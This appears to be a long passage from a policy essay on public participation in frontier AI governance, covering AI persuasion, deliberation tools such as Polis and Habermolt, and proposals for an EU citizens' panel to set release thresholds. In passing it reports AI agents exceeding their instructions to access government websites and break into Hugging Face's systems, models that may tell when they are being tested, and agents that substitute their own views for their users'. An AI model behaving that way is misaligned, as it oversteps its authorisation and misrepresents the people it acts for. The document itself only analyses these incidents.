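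Election campaigns have run into the same problem. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The paper also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

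### Votes and assemblies as targets

If a campaign texted a million voters and got the same response, between 1,700 and 3,400 of them would have a long conversation. If the chatbot changed the votes of 21% of those people, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would gain 360 to 710 votes. That would rarely decide a national election, but it is more than the 304 votes by which Karl Auerbach led Barbara Simons in first preferences, and several times the number of votes needed to win in Africa.

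A campaign can also win an open vote with low turnout by finding supporters instead of converting opponents. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, such as signing petitions and donating money. Registering for an online vote takes about as much effort. In 2000, Japanese companies had to email their own staff to get out the vote. An AI campaign could hold a separate conversation with everyone who replied, in any language.

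Adding a question on AI to a general election ballot is the best protection, because a few thousand extra votes then make little difference. But an effect of one point might still decide a very close referendum. The company that runs a popular chatbot could produce that effect without contacting anybody, and outsiders would find it hard to notice.

Members of a citizens' assembly have already agreed to listen. The hundred or so members spend weeks looking for information about one subject, so they are much more like Hackenburg's volunteers than like voters who ignore a text message. A lobbyist could reach all of them by offering a helpful AI research assistant. The effect would not have to last ten months either, since members may vote within weeks.

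Assemblies have some defences against AI persuasion. Members mostly talk face to face, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second, and the AI lost its advantage when limited to human writing speed. Its lead over human persuaders was also a little smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so an assembly's learning phase may help. Organisers can supply fact-checkers, as they did in Dallas, and warn members about AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even brief instruction gives some protection. Nobody has yet tested these defences together in a real assembly.

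Members will use chatbots at home whatever the organisers advise, so it would be more realistic to give them an assistant with published instructions and record its answers. People on each side could then check the answers.

### How Polis maps opinion

The main obstacle to larger deliberations is time. Several weekends are enough for a hundred people to hear one another out, but not for a hundred thousand. Polis, the platform Anthropic used for its public constitution, deals with this by keeping contributions very short.

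*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the data as a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Each cell contains the participant's vote on that statement, or is blank if they haven't seen it. Most cells stay blank, because participants keep adding statements and nobody has time to read them all. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, participants filled at most 14% of the grid.

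Polis therefore has to choose which statements to show each person next. It ranks them and picks at random, giving higher-ranked statements a better chance. This gives the software some control over the agenda, since a statement that few people see can't win much support.

The software then draws a map that places people who voted alike close together, and sorts them into groups. Participants can see which statements divide the groups and which ones every group accepts. They can respond by writing new statements, and the process repeats.

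Polis does not need a language model for any of this, and it leaves disagreements visible. But forged participants could do it particular harm. The consensus score that Anthropic used multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, which protects minorities but would also let a group of fake accounts veto a statement. For example, a statement with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.81. If an attacker added enough fake accounts to form a third group, and only 5% of them agreed, the score would fall to 0.04.

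### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in 2024. It produces, in five steps, a text that a small group can agree on.

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings to pick the best one.
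4. The participants read the statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft and rank new versions, and the participants judge the result.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated AI-drafted statements above those of human mediators. This is good evidence that AI can do the drafting, which takes up much of an assembly's time. It doesn't show that the AI's statements are more useful, because people may prefer a smooth text that avoids the hardest question.

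The Habermas Machine leaves the important work to the participants, who write the opinions and can object to the draft, so it does not save them much time.

### Agents that speak for people

Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, removes most of the remaining effort. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks for open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks the statements that others propose. The site uses these rankings to compare the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. A further rule settles circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and they receive a weekly email request to check the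 item that another AI rates most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes on their users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same few words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and keener users may have been more likely to give one, but the most natural explanation is that the model often supplied its own view when its notes didn't cover the user's.

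Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, since the agents were meant to save them time.

Google DeepMind's study of "pluralistic agents" tested a similar idea under more controlled conditions. Before involving any people, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented characters had to write rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed, because the agents already agreed. The researchers then changed the task to dividing a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority meant less for another.

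In 5,947 of these budget discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions at random to see which characters got their way. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least. A person could therefore gain influence by learning how to instruct an agent, or perhaps by paying for a better one. Human meetings also favour confident talkers, but a chair there can see who is talking too much.

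The 746 people who tried the system rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for leaving everything to a single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the 10-point scale agents closed only about half of the gap. People who spoke for themselves joined four AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a meeting of humans. Participants split evenly when asked about that comparison.

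Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate such a system. Their worry was justified, because the agents' instructions easily changed the budgets.

### Whether an agent can consent for someone

A language model had invented some of these "participants". Invented participants can help organisers rehearse a discussion or find gaps in a briefing, but they can't consent to anything because they aren't real people. A simulation of a real person can't consent on that person's behalf either, even if it predicts their answer correctly, just as a surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask.

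An agent that a real person has appointed is a harder case. People routinely delegate decisions to lawyers, members of parliament and proxies at shareholders' meetings. Low and colleagues cite research that defines a faithful agent as one that leads the group to the same outcome its user would have. If an agent always did this, insisting on the user's presence might seem pedantic.

In Google DeepMind's study, people who sent an agent changed their own budgets by 13.9 points on average, nearly as much as the 15.4 points among those who took part themselves. They evidently learned something from the process without speaking in it. This weakens the objection that people's earlier views are a poor guide to what they would have accepted, because people often change their minds in a discussion.

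The stronger objection is that Habermolt's users may have less control over their agents than a shareholder has over a proxy. A shareholder knows which meeting the proxy is for and can usually say how to vote, while Habermolt's agents may join discussions that their users have never heard of. In AFRINIC's election, members noticed and denied the authority attributed to them in documents, but Habermolt's users might not notice what was said on their behalf. Delegation could amount to consent if people chose the subject, saw what the agent planned to say and could withdraw it before the decision. But doing this would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

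Consent also matters when people disagree with the outcome. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people were shown decisions that went against their stated preferences, on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some could first explore a display of other participants' views, which included recordings of those participants describing their experiences to an AI interviewer. Those who did rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with.

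This use of AI is promising because it helps people hear one another instead of replacing them. However, the decisions didn't affect anybody's pay. A sponsor could also use moving personal stories to get people to accept a decision they had good reason to oppose.

On present evidence, agents are useful for collecting people's opinions but poor at giving consent on their behalf. An AI company could reasonably use agents to find objections it had missed, but not to claim that a million people had approved its plans because a million agents had.

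### When the company's own model writes the summary

Somebody has to turn thousands of opinions into a page that a board or a minister will read. In the Google DeepMind study, Google's Gemini drafted the policy on AI safety, a subject in which Google has a stake. OpenAI likewise used its own model to compare public opinion with the company's rules. A human employee would face the same conflict of interest, but a model can summarise every contribution at once, so any slant would affect how all of them are summarised.

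A summary can be accurate and still help the company. For example, if 60% of participants want a model withdrawn and 70% want clearer warnings, a summary could begin with the warnings without saying anything false. Neither company's study tested whether its model favoured the company, so there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

There is good evidence that the choice of model can change a result without anyone intending it. Low and colleagues asked two AI judges which of two group statements Habermolt's agents would prefer. A statement from a model told to be specific won 26% of its comparisons when an OpenAI model was the judge, and 87% when an Anthropic model was. A company that used only one of these judges would have reported a clear finding for or against the statement, depending on which judge it used.

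Using models from several companies would expose disagreements like this one. It would help less on questions where the whole industry shares an interest, such as whether to license AI developers. Publishing the original contributions would let outsiders write a rival summary, though participants might then say less about their private lives.

The simplest safeguard is to let participants read the summary and vote on whether it is fair before it reaches the company. The Habermas Machine already collects criticisms from its users, but in 2025 OpenAI did not show its participants the final proposals. If there are too many participants to ask, a randomly chosen group could check the summary against a sample of the original comments. They could do that in a day or two without the company having to reveal anything confidential.

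## Which frontier AI decisions the public could make, and by what route

An assembly that meets at weekends could help an AI company rewrite the rules for how a chatbot behaves, which can take months, but it couldn't help decide whether to stop a training run when the company may have less than an hour. Some decisions also depend on secret or highly technical evidence, and companies hold most of the legal power to make them.

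### Four kinds of decision

| Decision | Time available | Secrecy | Expertise needed | Who has legal power now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for model behaviour | Months | Low, since companies can publish the rules | Little for most questions | The company, within general law |
| Conditions for release | Weeks for one model, a year or more for general conditions | High for test results | A lot for the tests, less for deciding how much risk to accept | The company, though the EU can restrict a model in its own market |
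| Pace of training | Under an hour in an emergency, weeks for a planned delay | Very high | A lot | Almost entirely the company |
| Access to models and their benefits | Usually months or years | Some, mainly about costs and security | Mostly economics | The company sets prices and picks customers, but governments can tax, subsidise and regulate |

Rules for how AI models behave are the easiest to open to the public, and companies have already consulted people about them. Decisions about who gets access first are also suitable for public input. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving advanced AI to people who defend computer systems before attackers get the same abilities. Somebody then has to decide whether hospitals,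 banks or poorer countries come first, and people without technical training can judge what would be fair.

*Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits more widely, and letting more people govern it. These goals can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights lets more people use and develop the model, but it may do so without asking the public. If the public had a vote, it might keep the weights private, so democratic governance could reduce access.

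OpenAI uses "democratic governance" to mean transparency rules, stronger public institutions, better cyber defence, and coordination between companies and governments. This is a fair use of the term because elected governments can supply democratic authority, but none of these measures would give people a say beyond the vote they already have.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced software that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. No public process could operate that quickly.

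OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as its second pause in three months. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Eleven days is too short even to recruit a citizens' assembly. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to judge whether it had met that condition.

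During the pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's decision was less rushed. On 30 November it revealed that it had delayed training its next model (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Pretraining, the first main stage of training, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and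 better alignment, so that the model would more reliably behave as intended.

A panel that already existed could have met during those six weeks, but waiting for it would have given competitors time to catch up. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week consultation before a training run would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

All three decisions were cautious, and the public might have been less so. Many users would probably have liked Astra sooner. The case for involving the public is that outsiders could not know beforehand what the companies would do, or whether they would be as cautious again when they had more to lose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

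### Setting thresholds in advance

The public cannot vote during an emergency, but it can help write the rules that staff follow in one. For example, OpenAI's procedure stops a run after an alarm unless the people who want to continue can show that the alarm is false. A randomly selected panel could decide whether that is the right default without knowing how the monitoring software works.

Release thresholds combine a technical question with a political one. Engineers can measure how often a model like Astra does something serious that nobody authorised, but they have no special authority to decide how often is acceptable. Suppose a panel accepts one such action in 10,000 tasks. If a model's true failure rate is $p$, its chance of completing $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance below 5%, the testers need

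$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A limit of one failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a million would require about three million. The panel could then weigh the extra safety against the extra delay. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model can tell when it is being tested. Panel members would need to know this before they chose a limit.

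Training could have thresholds too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of those fields. In a later proposal, the company called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal left open both the threshold and how to pass the check, according to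 *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Experts would have to design that check, but the public could help decide how sure the experts must be before training continues.

Thresholds also go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a figure chosen when that much computing was rare. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework when it announced its August pause. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical (Axios). Updating the framework was reasonable, but a threshold does not bind a company that can rewrite it whenever a model is about to cross it.

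### A standing panel for release conditions

A permanent panel could revise the thresholds regularly without leaving the job to the companies. The EU would be a suitable place for one, because it can already restrict a model in its own market. However, the AI Act does not require approval before release, so the EU would have to amend it.

The panel would have 120 residents, chosen by a two-stage lottery with quotas for age, sex, education and country, as well as for attitude to AI to limit self-selection. Members would serve for 18 months, with 40 replaced every six months. Each new group would get three weekends of preparation before voting.

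A random sample of 120 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A condition would therefore need 60% support, or 72 votes, so that one backed by only a minority of the public would be unlikely to pass by chance. This is only a rough guide, because the panel's members are volunteers and influence one another.

| Time of year | Work |
|---|---|
| January–February | The regulator reports on the past year's tests and incidents, and members choose their priorities |
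| March–April | Companies, their critics and independent evaluators give evidence |
| May–June | Members draft conditions, and technical staff turn them into tests and try them on existing models |
| July | Members vote |
| August–September | The European Commission responds |
| The following January | The conditions take effect for a year |

A company would submit its evidence to the regulator at least 30 days before releasing a model. The regulator would check the evidence against conditions that had been public for months, so the company would not have to wait for the panel to discuss its model. In an emergency, the regulator could suspend a release for up to 60 days while the panel met to confirm or lift the suspension.

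The French climate convention cost about €6,000 per participant per session. At that price, ten sessions a year for a 120-person panel would cost €7.2 million, or about €9 million after adding a quarter for inflation. Interpreters and a permanent staff of about 20 might add €4 million. This rough estimate of €13 million a year comes to about three cents per EU resident. Testing the models would cost extra. A compulsory levy on AI developers could fund the panel, so that it would not depend on company grants.

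Only twelve members, drawn by lot for each subject, would need to see confidential material. They would sign confidentiality agreements, read the full test results in a secure room with technical advisers the panel had hired, and tell the other members whether the public summary was fair. To set a condition on biological weapons, for instance, the panel would need to know how much a model could help an attacker and how reliable the tests were, but not the instructions the model had produced.

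The law would have to give the panel a right to documents, including unfavourable results, like the right Karl Auerbach used to see ICANN's records. Companies would have 14 days to answer members' written questions.

The Commission would have 60 days to adopt each condition or publish its reasons for refusing. If it did neither, the condition would take effect, so officials could not block it by doing nothing. The European Parliament could still overturn a condition, so people who disliked one could vote out the politicians who let it stand.

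The panel would also need to know how models behave after release. Dai and colleagues offer the American system for reporting vaccine side effects as a template. Anyone can file a report, and officials investigate if a problem appears more often than expected, as heart inflammation did after some COVID-19 vaccinations. If the EU's regulator ran a similar system for AI, a cluster of reports could trigger a review of a condition before the year was over.

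The design's biggest gap is that a model can do damage before release. During internal tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and rules for external deployment would not have prevented that incident. The panel should therefore also be able to set conditions for internal use, but the EU would find these much harder to enforce on computers in the United States.

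Experts would also retain much influence, because members would rely on them to explain the risks and design the tests. If the law confined the panel to release conditions, it could not consider whether anyone should build more capable models at all. Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The public has not had the chance to say whether it agrees with him.

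### Ways to make a decision binding

| Route | Example | Who can enforce it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The EU's AI Act | Regulators and courts | Legislators change the law |
| Regulator | An order by the European Commission to restrict a model | The Commission, subject to the courts | The regulator changes its policy or loses in court |
| Company charter or board seats | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors, trustees and some shareholders | The company and its investors change the arrangement |
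| Voluntary pledge | The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | A company stops complying |

Statutes have the most force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, require safety measures, and restrict them or take them off the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to take a model off the market is the stronger threat, because a company might accept the fine if the model is profitable enough.

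The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before these powers took effect. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions with Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. But a statute can set up a procedure once and leave the details to a faster body, as with the panel described above. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it covers release much better than training.

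A regulator can sometimes act without a new law. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. This would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but a president who opposed the policy could appoint people to reverse it.

Some laws enforce standards that the companies write themselves. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both the Californian and the European rules. Such laws are better than pledges because companies can face penalties for breaking their commitments, but the companies still choose much of what they commit to.

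Reserving board seats for the public would bring outsiders closest to confidential decisions. Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they choose their own successors and the public does not elect them. A legal right to decide may also not be enough to make a decision last. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return.

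Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of the people each company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to do this. The public has no legal standing to enforce what the arrangement seems to offer, and ICANN's voters in 2000 were in the same position.

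Voluntary pledges are the quickest but weakest route. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order describing government review of frontier models as a voluntary collaboration. He had rejected an earlier version because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The White House accord that followed in September only vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations". Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

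The proposal for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees, shows why the route matters. Amodei compared them to supervisors in banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also doubted that evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what Anthropic pays the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there. By November, Amodei had included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation, which partly answers Karpf's objections. A law would still need to specify who pays the evaluators and how soon they may join a company they have inspected.

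### One coordinator and many rivals

ICANN is a poor model for these arrangements in one important respect. The domain name system had a single root, so changing ICANN's board could in principle change the rules for everyone. Public control of Anthropic's board would not give the public control of other AI companies.

Charles Mok makes a similar point in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. He has long been involved with ICANN and sits on its nominating committee, but does not think ICANN can be a model for AI. The early internet's founders wanted one internet for the whole world, whereas hardly anyone wants one AI. Users want competing products, and many governments want national AI systems to protect their autonomy and languages. ICANN also receives regular income because each domain name has to be unique and a registry can charge for it. AI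 has no comparable fee, so a public body would need funding from taxes or a levy.

Because AI companies compete, people who dislike one chatbot can switch to another, which ICANN's users could not do. But switching does not protect them from a dangerous model that somebody else uses.

Competition also discourages AI companies from slowing down. Two companies might prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does best if it races while the other slows, so both may keep racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry this way. Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, did not believe the company really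 wanted to slow down.

A public panel attached to one company could therefore make that company more cautious while a less careful rival took its customers. A statute avoids this by binding every company that operates in its jurisdiction, but the same problem arises between countries. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and an EU panel would have no authority over training in either country. It could still set a condition for selling to the EU's 450 million people, and most companies would rather meet that condition than lose the market.

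Mok would keep ICANN's idea that people outside companies and governments should share power from the start. But ICANN's board was able to abolish the elected seats, so any public body for AI should have its powers set out in a law that neither the companies nor the regulator can amend.

### The case against democratising AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that broader and deeper public participation is the wrong goal. He says it answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses too many resources, creates moral blind spots and does little about the injustices that lead people to call for it.

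He argues that a decision doesn't need the public's consent to be legitimate just because it affects people. A state can force people to obey, so it owes them a justification that a company selling software may not. This argument is convincing for most AI products, but less convincing for a model that could help attackers shut down a hospital, because the company then exposes people to a danger they never accepted and can't avoid by refusing to buy the product.

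The objection that a citizens' panel would duplicate existing institutions is stronger in the EU than in the United States. The EU already has an elected parliament, a detailed AI law and a regulator, so a panel might add little. The US federal government has relied largely on voluntary arrangements. Elections are also a crude way to express a view on a single subject, as Boulder City's vote for mayor showed.

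Himmelreich worries that demanding participation unfairly burdens people who have little time to spare. This is a strong objection to open consultations and worldwide votes, which favour people with free time. Choosing 120 people by lottery and paying them for the substantial time they give reduces the problem, because no one else has to take part.

He is also right that participation often cannot fix injustice. If a hiring program discriminates because an employer's past decisions did, a vote on the program will not change the employer. But a panel on release conditions has the narrower purpose of deciding how much risk companies may impose on others.

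Himmelreich would improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executive bodies that already make and carry out decisions, rather than leave AI to the companies. The EU design, a panel with a legal role inside a regulator, is fairly close to this, so his arguments are stronger against mass participation than against that design.

Aviv Ovadya, one of Seger's co-authors, is more willing to start with the companies. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021) he proposed that social media platforms give difficult policy questions to assemblies of randomly selected people, and in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) he extended the idea to AI. Companies already operate across borders, so they could convene people from many countries without waiting for a treaty. He and several colleagues later proposed a scale for measuring how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over, which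 would help outsiders distinguish a binding process from a survey.

His approach is the most practical one for rules of model behaviour, where a company can act quickly and can usually reverse a mistake. It is riskier for decisions about release and training, where the company has the most to lose by obeying an assembly. A company could reduce that risk by signing a contract that lets an independent body enforce the assembly's decision, but no exercise so far has included such a contract.

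Himmelreich's worry about moral blind spots is the hardest to answer. Participants tend to concentrate on harms they can picture and people they know, so an EU panel might approve a model that was safe for Europeans but dangerous in countries with weaker computer security. Organisers could invite witnesses from those countries, but witnesses can't vote. A worldwide panel could include people from those countries as voting members, but no existing authority could make every company obey its decisions.
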